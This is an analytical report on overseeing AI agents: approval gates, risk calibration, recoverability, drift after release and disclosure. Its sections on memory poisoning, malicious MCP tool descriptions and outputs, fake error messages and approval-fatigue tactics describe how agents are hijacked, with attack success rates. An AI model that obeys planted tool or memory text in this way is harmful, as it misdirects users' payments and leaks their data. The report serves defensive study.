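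According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), major platforms have converged on a similar procedure, in which the agent pauses before a consequential action, presents structured information and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can also hand control to a person, who can change the details before the action runs.

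### CORA: acting within a risk budget

Software can decide which actions need a person's attention. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) checks each action a phone agent proposes before it runs. A model called the Guardian gives the action a risk score from 0 to 1, based on the user's goal, the screen, the recent history and the action. If the score is at or below a threshold τ, the action runs. Otherwise CORA withholds the action, and a second model decides whether to ask the user, send the agent back to reconsider or end the task. Both models judge the action against a frozen copy of the user's goal, so text on the screen can't replace the goal, though it may still mislead the models.

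To set the threshold, CORA uses n past actions with known outcomes and picks the largest τ for which:

(H(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

H(τ) is the number of harmful actions in that set that the gate would have allowed, and α is the risk budget. With 999 past actions and a 1% budget, the gate may allow at most nine harmful ones.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that past and future actions would be equally likely in any order. If this holds, on average at most a share α of proposed actions will be both harmful and executed. Because the formula counts every proposed action, Feng and colleagues slightly overstate the guarantee when they describe a 1% budget as meaning that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. If the gate executes only half of the proposed actions, up to 2% of the executed ones could be harmful.

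A 1% budget is also generous, allowing an average of 0.4 harmful actions over a 40-action task. If only 0.1% of an agent's proposals are unsafe, the agent meets the budget with no gate. Limiting harm to one harmful action per 1,000 such tasks would require α = 0.000025, for which the formula requires at least 39,999 labelled actions.

Exchangeability is doubtful in practice because one action affects the next, apps change, and attackers choose when to act. CORA can give more weight to past actions from the apps now in use, and it keeps blocks of related actions together during calibration. These adjustments don't restore the guarantee against an attacker.

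Feng and colleagues tested CORA on Phone-Harm, which has 150 harmful tasks and 150 harmless ones. The table gives percentages for the harmful tasks.

| Measure | GPT-5, no gate | AutoGLM, no gate | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | 0.40 | 3.58 | 4.37 |
| Goal achievement | 37.50 | 44.44 | 79.80 |
| Unnecessary interventions | 0.80 | 1.58 | 19.23 |

CORA had a slightly higher harm rate than AutoGLM without a gate. It mainly improved goal achievement, which here measures whether the system intervened correctly over a whole task. Feng and colleagues attribute GPT-5's low harm rate to extreme caution or early stopping.

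On the harmless tasks, CORA intervened unnecessarily 0.42% of the time. On MobileRisk, a separate benchmark, it caught 76% of unsafe cases but also flagged 54% of safe ones. A developer therefore can't assume that a false-alarm rate measured on one set of apps will hold on another.

### VeriSafe Agent: checking formal rules

VeriSafe Agent replaces the risk score with logic. Lee, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification*, use a model to translate the user's request into rules before the agent acts. "Reserve restaurant R before 7 PM" becomes roughly:

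name = R ∧ date = today ∧ time < 19:00 ∧ available → Reserve

The agent may make the reservation only when every condition on the left side of the rule is true. The app's developers declare the relevant states and what changes them, usually in five to ten lines of code per state. When the agent proposes a tap, code inside the app reports the state the tap would produce, and VeriSafe Agent compares that state with the rules.

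VeriSafe Agent blocks a critical action, such as making a reservation, until every condition holds. At ordinary steps, it only warns about an unmet condition, because the agent it checks may still be working toward it. For example, an agent that has to buy three apples may have only one in the basket so far.

Lee and colleagues tested VeriSafe Agent on 300 instructions across 18 apps. The recorded actions matched the instruction in half the cases, and in the other half the researchers had changed a detail so that they no longer matched. VeriSafe Agent judged 94.3% of the cases correctly without a stored list of relevant conditions and 98.33% with one. With the list, it raised four false alarms and missed one error. These rates are for whole tasks, and the same rates per action would be much worse.

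The rule-based feedback also helped the agent complete more tasks. M3A, an agent based on GPT-4o, completed 10 of 25 difficult tasks without feedback, 19 with the basic version and 23 with the stored conditions. Having another model review its actions didn't help it complete any of the 15 tasks it had failed without feedback.

The researchers labelled the apps' screens by hand because they had no access to the source code. Someone would have to do equivalent work for every app in a deployment. A mistranslated request can also block a correct action permanently.

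Another weakness is that the agent itself marks which actions are critical, and it marks those that achieve one of the request's stated objectives. Sending isn't an objective of "draft, don't send", so an unwanted send might trigger only a warning, or no warning at all. A developer would need the app or the harness to mark critical actions to enforce such bans.

### When most alerts are false

Suppose a task takes 40 actions, 0.1% of actions are unsafe, and a checker catches 90% of the unsafe ones but also flags 2% of the safe ones. The probability that an alert is real is:

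(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 0.043

About one alert in 23 is real. A user who runs ten tasks a day would see about eight alerts daily and a real one roughly every three days. About 55% of tasks would have at least one false alarm.

Catching every unsafe action would hardly help, because only one alert in 21 would then be real. Reducing false alarms from 2% to 0.2% would make nearly one in three real. Checking fewer actions can help even more. If all the unsafe actions fall among two high-impact actions per task, using the original checker on only those two would produce an alert about once in 13 tasks, and nearly half of the alerts would be real.

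*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents' file operations and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, some to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't explain what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain anything. Reports of problems can't show how often users approve carelessly when nothing goes wrong. Still, in responses quoted in the Singapore Consensus, Perplexity and Anthropic both name approval fatigue as a core weakness.

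Attackers may get a user to approve a harmful action by triggering many harmless approval requests first, or by making the agent write a reassuring summary of the action. An approval screen for a payment is therefore safer if the harness takes the recipient and amount from the pending request rather than from the agent's description.

### What the user can undo

An action is recoverable if the user can return to an acceptable state before serious harm occurs, with reasonable effort and expense. This depends on where the action's effects are as well as on whether the software has an "undo" button.

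| Arrangement | What the user can recover | What may be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Everything, until someone sends it | Earlier wording, if the agent overwrote it |
| Recycle bin | Deleted files or messages | Anything removed after the bin expires or the agent empties it |
| Snapshot | The machine's earlier files and settings | The user's own later work, and anything already sent outside |
| Irreversible action | Nothing without someone else's help | Money, privacy or a deadline |

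An action needs more oversight the harder it is to undo. When an agent moves a file to the recycle bin, checking afterward can be as good as checking beforehand. Lee and colleagues point out that checking after a payment or a sent message can't prevent the harm.

Restoring a desktop snapshot doesn't undo an agent's actions outside that desktop. *TClone* (2026), which describes a way to copy live desktops quickly, warns that desktops don't distinguish actions an agent is only trying out from those it means to keep. An agent that tries five approaches on five copies could submit the same form five times, and deleting four of the copies wouldn't withdraw the forms they had submitted.

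Developers can also make actions recoverable. A mail program that waits ten minutes before sending gives the user time to cancel, and an agent that fills a shopping basket can leave the user to place the order. But an agent with permission to empty the recycle bin can make an ordinary deletion permanent.

### Frequent or well-placed approvals

The argument for frequent approval is that nobody can list every dangerous action in advance. A harmless-looking click may accept a contract, and several steps that are each safe can together leak data. Asking each time also gives the user a chance to catch a misunderstanding of the task before the agent reaches the last step.

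The argument for fewer approvals is that users pay less attention to each request when they get many. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user catches 90% of unsafe actions when asked twice per task but only 20% when asked 40 times. If the two high-impact actions include 80% of the unsafe ones, asking about only those two catches 72% of the unsafe actions, compared with 20% for asking about everything. Asking about everything would do better only if those two included less than about 22% of the unsafe ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who tire and similarly finds that sending more actions for review can make a system less safe, though it didn't test people.

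Ding and colleagues' results weaken the claim that checking each step helps a reviewer notice a dangerous sequence. In one of their multi-agent systems, the model that assigned the work refused 15 of 80 risky tasks when it described each task as a whole, but only five when it divided them into small steps. People may differ from models, but a user who sees only "click Continue" lacks the same context.

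Fewer, better-placed approvals seem the better default, provided that code outside the model enforces them and that unfamiliar actions count as high-impact until someone has classified them. Frequent confirmation still makes sense during an agent's first days on a new task, when the user doesn't yet know where it goes wrong. Companies that rely on reviewers can also test the reviewers' attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known bad actions among the real ones and giving reviewers who miss them a break or more training.

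The harness can enforce some limits without asking the user for approval. As in the plumber example, it can withhold permission to send mail. The agent then can't send the message even if the instruction "don't send it" is lost, and the user has no prompt to approve by mistake.

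## Memory, extensions and change after release

A test covers the system as it was on the day of the test, and parts of that system keep changing afterwards. For example, withholding an agent's permission to send mail protects the user during the test. That protection can later be lost if the user grants the permission for another task and forgets to revoke it, or if an updated mail extension adds its own way to send.

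Changes to the model, the interface or the surrounding tools after release can make earlier tests invalid. Assurance is evidence that still applies to the system now running, so even an accurate test report may provide none if that system uses a different model.

A company that serves a new model under an old name causes drift, even though its customers changed nothing. An agent that succeeds in seven of ten runs every month is inconsistent, but it hasn't drifted. A fault that someone discovers late isn't drift either. If an agent has always mishandled leap years, only the date has changed when it first fails on 29 February, and a test could have exposed the fault before release.

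Each test result r depends on certain parts of the system, which form the set D(r). The result clearly still applies at time t if:

c_t = c_0 for every part c in D(r)

Here c_0 is the part as tested, and c_t is the part now. Many changes are harmless, so this condition is stricter than necessary. But when it fails, someone has to either repeat the test or show that the change doesn't matter.

### Memory that carries over

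Some agents save notes, such as "the user prefers aisle seats", and the harness adds the relevant ones to the model's context in later tasks. Memory poisoning means planting a false or malicious note.

Suppose a user asks an agent on Monday to compare suppliers. An attacker has planted text on one of the pages it reads, claiming that a supplier has changed its bank account, and the agent saves this as a useful fact. On Thursday, the user asks the agent to pay that supplier. The harness retrieves the note, the model treats it as information from the user, and the money goes to the attacker. A classifier that scans Thursday's pages finds nothing, because the agent read the planted text on Monday.

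The attack succeeds only if the agent saves the note, keeps it, retrieves it during a relevant task and acts on it. Any of these steps can fail, but a saved note can have many chances to work. If the harness retrieves the note in 5% of later tasks and the agent acts on it in 20% of those, the attack has a 1% chance of succeeding in each task. Over 200 independent tasks, the chance that it succeeds at least once is about 87%.

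Memory can also weaken designs that isolate the planner from untrusted content. CaMeL's planner is safe from such content because it reads only the user's request. If a harness added saved notes to that request, any untrusted text in the notes could reach the planner.

*Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that order food, handle purchases in shops and book travel against five kinds of attack, including tampered memory. In some attacks, a later user request activated a trigger in the planted memory. Across 750 tasks, attacks succeeded against seven agents at average rates of 25% to 60%.

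Those averages also cover attacks through the user's request, the environment, tool results and the system prompt, so they don't measure memory poisoning alone. Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker could alter memory, tool results or the system prompt. In the shop tasks, text planted in the environment worked 16% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14% on Gemini 3 Flash. Attacks on tool results and the system prompt worked more than 80% of the time on four agents, including Gemini.

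Zheng and colleagues gave the attacker access to the memory from the start, so the results don't show how often an outsider could get a note saved. The agents also called tools in a simulated service instead of operating a screen.

A harness can reduce the risk by storing the source and date of each note. It could then refuse to use a note from a web page when choosing where to send money, while still using it to choose a seat. Users also need a way to read and delete notes, including ones that were true when saved but are now out of date.

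### Private data on the screen

A screenshot captures everything visible on the screen, including information the task doesn't require. An agent that downloads an invoice may also capture a bank balance in another window, a message with a login code, or a password the user has chosen to display. Many harnesses send each screenshot to a remote model, and if they also log the screenshots, the data remains in the log after the task ends. These logs help users investigate mistakes, but they can also be a privacy risk.

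*GUIGuard-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,080 screenshots from 241 agent runs on Android phones and PCs. Annotators marked each private item and recorded its category, its risk level and whether the task needed it. The researchers then asked eight models to find and label the items. The table gives the models' average scores in percent.

| What the model had to do | Android | PC |
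|---|---|---|
| Say whether a screenshot contains private data | 89.0 | 63.3 |
| Find each private item | 52.9 | 13.5 |
| Find it and get its category, risk level and necessity right | 8.8 | 0.6 |

A local filter would need to find each private item to hide it before the screenshot leaves the computer. At the detection rate for PCs, it would miss more than 86% of them. Wang and colleagues suggest that detection is harder on desktops because they show more text and more private items at once.

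The scoring rule probably makes the models look worse at hiding data than they are. An item counts as found only if the model reads its text and draws a box whose overlap with the annotator's box is at least 0.6. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box that fully covers the annotator's box but is twice as large scores 0.5, so it counts as a miss even though it would hide the item.

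Hiding private data can also affect an agent's work. Wang and colleagues hid private items in recorded screenshots in four ways, including black boxes and replacement text, and used GPT-5 to compare each model's plans before and after. Claude Sonnet 4.6's plans changed least, and commercial models' plans were more consistent on Android than on PCs. Because the test replayed recorded screenshots, it did not measure whether the agents could still finish their tasks.

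Given these results, keeping private data off the screen is safer than relying on a model to find it. The agent can work in a separate browser profile with notifications off, and the harness can fill in passwords without showing them to the model.

### Tools that carry an attacker's text

Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A tool's developer supplies its name, description and parameters. The harness puts the names and descriptions in the model's system prompt, so an attacker who publishes a tool can place text among the agent developer's instructions. The attacker can also put text in the tool's output. Even a legitimate tool can return an attacker's text if it retrieves reviews or comments.

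In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten models with real tools on 2,000 attack cases. They altered ordinary tools to create 405 malicious ones. The table gives attack success rates in percent for five single attacks and for all 12 attack types, some of which are combinations.

| Attack | Ten-model average | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool asks for information it doesn't need | 76.50 | 98.75 | 93.75 |
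| The output imitates a message from the user | 45.69 | 0.33 | 46.89 |
| The output contains a false error with instructions | 39.21 | 1.31 | 65.90 |
| The description contains instructions | 20.21 | 48.85 | 66.89 |
| An honest tool retrieves planted instructions | 20.00 | 30.00 | 40.00 |
| All 12 types | 40.35 | 37.17 | 52.51 |

GPT-5 almost never followed instructions in fake error messages or in text imitating the user, but it followed those in tool descriptions about half the time. The descriptions were in the system prompt, which OpenAI's instruction hierarchy ranks above tool outputs. This may explain the difference, although the study didn't test the cause. If it does, developers could reduce the risk by moving third-party tool descriptions out of the system prompt.

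The 76.5% figure is less serious than it sounds because the unnecessary parameter in the paper's examples is for the name of the language model, which an agent might reasonably consider harmless. The same method could still expose valuable information if the tool requested an address or an access key.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable because they use tools and follow instructions better. DeepSeek-V3.1 supports this, with the highest attack success rate (60.94%) and the highest task completion under attack (86.37%). But a more capable model isn't necessarily more vulnerable, since GPT-5 completed 84.33% of the tasks with a below-average attack success rate.

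They also tested MCIP, a classifier that looks for risky tool use. It reduced the average attack success rate from 40.35% to 28.69%, but task completion fell from 56.50% to 48.91%. To weigh the two, they multiply task completion by the share of attacks that fail:

resilience = task completion × (1 − attack success rate)

By this measure, the average rose only from 33.70% to 34.88%, and GPT-5's score fell. However, the formula gives the same score, 0.5, to an agent that completes every task but obeys half the attacks and to one that completes half the tasks but obeys no attacks. A user who lets an agent make payments would probably prefer the one that obeys no attacks.

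*MCPSecBench* (2025) covers 17 types of attack on Claude, OpenAI and the coding tool Cursor, and reports successful attacks through every part of the system it examined. Some weaknesses affected all three platforms, while others depended on the platform and model. The tests use tool calls instead of screen control, and the models are now old.

A tool that passes a safety check at installation can become unsafe later, because its owner can change its description or output. A harness can store a copy of the approved description and stop using the tool if the description changes. This doesn't work for outputs, because they are supposed to change.

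#### Tools that websites offer

WebMCP is a proposed way for websites to offer tools to agents in the browser. An airline might offer a tool that books a flight, so the agent wouldn't have to find and click the right buttons. Google opened a public trial in Chrome 149 and in October 2026 still described the design as subject to change.

The guidance for agent developers from Google Chrome (2026) warns of hidden instructions in tool descriptions and in outputs that include other people's content. It recommends:

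- limiting the length of outputs and the sites an agent can interact with;
- asking the user before an action, unless the tool is clearly read-only;
- marking outside text as data, either with tags or by encoding it;
- scanning descriptions and outputs for attacks;
- having a separate model compare each planned action with the user's request.

Google Chrome's list of firm rules includes a system prompt instruction for the model to recognise labels for untrusted content. This measure is weaker than the others because the model can ignore the instruction.

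Google Chrome describes labels that website developers can give to tools that return untrusted content, only read data or have serious consequences. These labels help when an honest shop warns that its reviews come from strangers. But each site writes its own labels, so a malicious shop could mark a purchase tool as read-only. A harness therefore shouldn't skip the user's approval because of a label from an untrusted site.

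Browser extensions create a similar problem. Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns* quotes Chrome's reminder that an extension with permission to access a site can already alter its pages by running code. If a user has given a shopping extension access to every site, an update to that extension can therefore change what the agent sees on the user's banking site.

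### How much a new interface costs

*TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) measures how agents cope when a site's design changes. It uses an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions. The first five run from the early web to current design, and the sixth is simpler. The tasks and data stay the same across versions, while the layout, code and steps needed to complete a task vary. For example, one early design has its search box at the bottom of the page, and a modern version of the shop shows pop-up advertisements.

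Success rates varied more across versions for agents that relied on images. Qwen3-VL-8B, working from screenshots with numbered labels, completed 2.6% of tasks on its worst version and 21.4% on its best. With the accessibility tree, its success rate ranged from 19.4% to 27.5%. People reportedly scored 97.1% on every version.

Training on one version could make an agent worse on others. The table gives success rates in percent for Qwen3-4B, which took the accessibility tree as input.

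| Training | V1 | V2 | V3 | V4 | V5 | V6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Version 1 only | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Version 5 only | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

The agent trained on version 1 lost 13.3 points, well over half its success rate, when it moved to version 5. It did worse there than the untrained model, and training had raised its success rate on version 1 by only one point. The agent trained on five versions scored 29.7% on a sixth that was not used in its training, nearly as high as on the other five. It also had about five times as much training data, so the variety of versions may explain only part of its higher scores.

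Most updates are smaller than a jump between eras of web design. The version 1 agent scored 3.9 points lower on version 2, which is probably closer to the effect of an ordinary redesign. The models were also small, and stronger commercial agents may lose less. But average success doesn't capture the danger of every change, because a small change to a payment page could remove a safeguard and leave the success rate almost the same.

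### When a site moves its confirmation step

Suppose an agent pays supplier invoices through a portal. Clicking "Pay" opens a page with the amount and a "Confirm payment" button, and the harness holds the click on that button until the user approves it. The bank separately limits each payment to $600. The portal's owner then moves the confirmation step to the start of the session, where the user ticks a box once to accept all payments. Clicking "Pay" now sends the money immediately.

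| Earlier test result | Does it still apply? |
|---|---|
| The bank refuses payments over $600 | Yes, because the bank's rule doesn't depend on the portal's pages |
| The agent drafts emails consistently | Yes, because that task doesn't use the portal |
| The agent downloads the right invoice | Repeat a few runs if the invoice table changed |
| The agent pays the right invoice in ten runs out of ten | Repeat, because the steps are different |
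| The harness holds clicks on "Confirm payment" | Replace the test, because that click no longer sends the money |
| The agent resists planted text | Keep the general result, but test any new places where strangers can write |
| The harness detects changes before a click | Repeat on the new payment page |

The old test of the approval rule is the most misleading because it still passes on a saved copy of the portal, where the harness holds any click on "Confirm payment". On the redesigned live portal, the money leaves one click earlier. A rule that holds the payment request itself would still work if the portal sends the same request as before. Engineers can check this by comparing the old and new requests in a test account.

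An agent's memory can make a change to a website more harmful. Suppose the agent has saved a note that "Pay" opens a review page, but the button now submits the payment. The agent may click it just to check the amount. A defence against poisoned memory wouldn't remove the note, because it was true when the agent wrote it. Engineers should delete stored instructions for a page when they retest that page.

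### Pinning, regression suites and staged release

Version pinning means using one exact version of a component until someone chooses to change it. A company can pin its harness, its local tools and, if the provider allows it, the model. It usually can't pin a website, and a provider may withdraw an old model. Pinning also delays improvements. For example, a company that stayed on Claude Opus 4.5 would have missed the better resistance to planted instructions that Liao and colleagues measured in Opus 4.6.

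A regression suite is a fixed set of tests that engineers rerun after each change to check that what worked before still works. Tests on saved pages help isolate the effect of a new model because the pages stay the same. To detect a site redesign, engineers need to test regularly on the live site, preferably with an account that can't spend real money.

Because agents' results vary between runs, a test with few runs can miss a serious decline. Suppose an update reduces an agent's success rate on a task from 95% to 85%, and engineers investigate if at least three of 20 runs fail. They would catch the decline about 60% of the time, and would raise a false alarm about 7.5% of the time when nothing had changed. If they instead investigated when at least ten of 100 runs failed, they would catch it about 94% of the time, with false alarms about 3% of the time. Tests of hard rules need fewer runs,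 since code that blocks every payment should do so each time.

In a staged release, a developer gives the new version to a small share of users, watches for problems and then widens access. If problems appear, the developer can return everyone to the old version, although this doesn't reverse payments the agent has already made. Rare failures may also not appear in an early stage. If a new version handles 100 tasks a day and causes harm on average once in 1,000 tasks, the chance of at least one harm is under 10% on the first day and about 63% over the first ten days.

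### What developers disclose

Customers often can't tell whether a developer has run such tests. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded public information on 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. It found none for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact, including 24 of the 40 entries for browser agents. It found documented outside testing for only three agents.

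Only four agents had their own safety documents: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A document about the underlying model is a poor substitute because it doesn't cover the agent's memory, tools or permissions. Nearly all the agents used models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so one company's model update can cause drift in many products. Twenty agents supported MCP, so the attacks on tools are relevant to much of the market.

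Perplexity's Comet has the highest autonomy rating in the Index. Once a user sends a request, Comet proceeds without the approval steps that ChatGPT Agent uses for sensitive actions, and the user can't easily intervene. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation specific to Comet, no outside testing, no benchmark results and no documented sandbox, though Perplexity had published research on reducing prompt injection. Security researchers reported several injection weaknesses in Comet during 2025.

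The Index shows what companies had published, which may be less than what they had done. The researchers didn't test the agents, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments on their entries. Comet may also have changed since its entry was written, so the entry is weak evidence about the current version.

### Reliability profiles for banks

A proposal for financial services would attach an expiry date and a list of conditions to claims about an agent. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, circulated a working draft in September 2026. They define reliability as assurance that an agent stays within its intended limits, which is broader than repeated success on a task. Each profile describes one deployment, including its model version, harness, tools and permissions. Its scope is:

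S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

For deployment D, T is how independently the agent acts and O is the setting it works in. A⁺ and A⁻ are the kinds of action it may and may not take, and C is the set of controls around it. An invoice agent's profile might let it prepare supplier payments, require a person to approve each one and forbid it from changing account permissions.

The profile sets minimum results, called floors, before testing begins. If the agent fails a safety floor, the bank can't issue the profile, however good the average performance is. The other measures include repeated success, robustness, rule compliance, attempts at forbidden actions and recovery from errors, and many of them come from Rabanser and colleagues. The profile doesn't combine these measures into one score, so an agent can't make up for an unauthorised transfer by completing more routine tasks.

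The evidence for a profile can be the bank's description, the bank's tests or tests by an independent assessor. Each of the four parts of the scope (independence, setting, actions and controls) gets its own level of evidence, and the overall level is the lowest of them. A claim that people approve every important action also needs evidence from the approval logs. If reviewers accept nearly everything without taking time to read it, the profile must show the agent as more independent than its settings suggest.

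The draft distinguishes changes that void a profile, changes that need partial retesting and changes that have no effect. A profile would normally become void if a new kind of high-risk action is added, a critical control is removed or the model receives an update that can alter tested behaviour. The last condition leaves room for dispute, because almost any model update can alter behaviour. A bank that wants to avoid retesting has an incentive to decide that an update doesn't meet this condition.

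Most of the listed changes are ones the bank or its suppliers make to the agent. A redesigned payment portal isn't clearly on the list, so the bank would have to notice the redesign through monitoring or add it to the profile's own list. Hsu and colleagues mention the alternative of having a profile expire after a fixed number of days unless someone renews it with fresh evidence. With a 30-day limit, the profile could still describe the old payment portal for up to a month.
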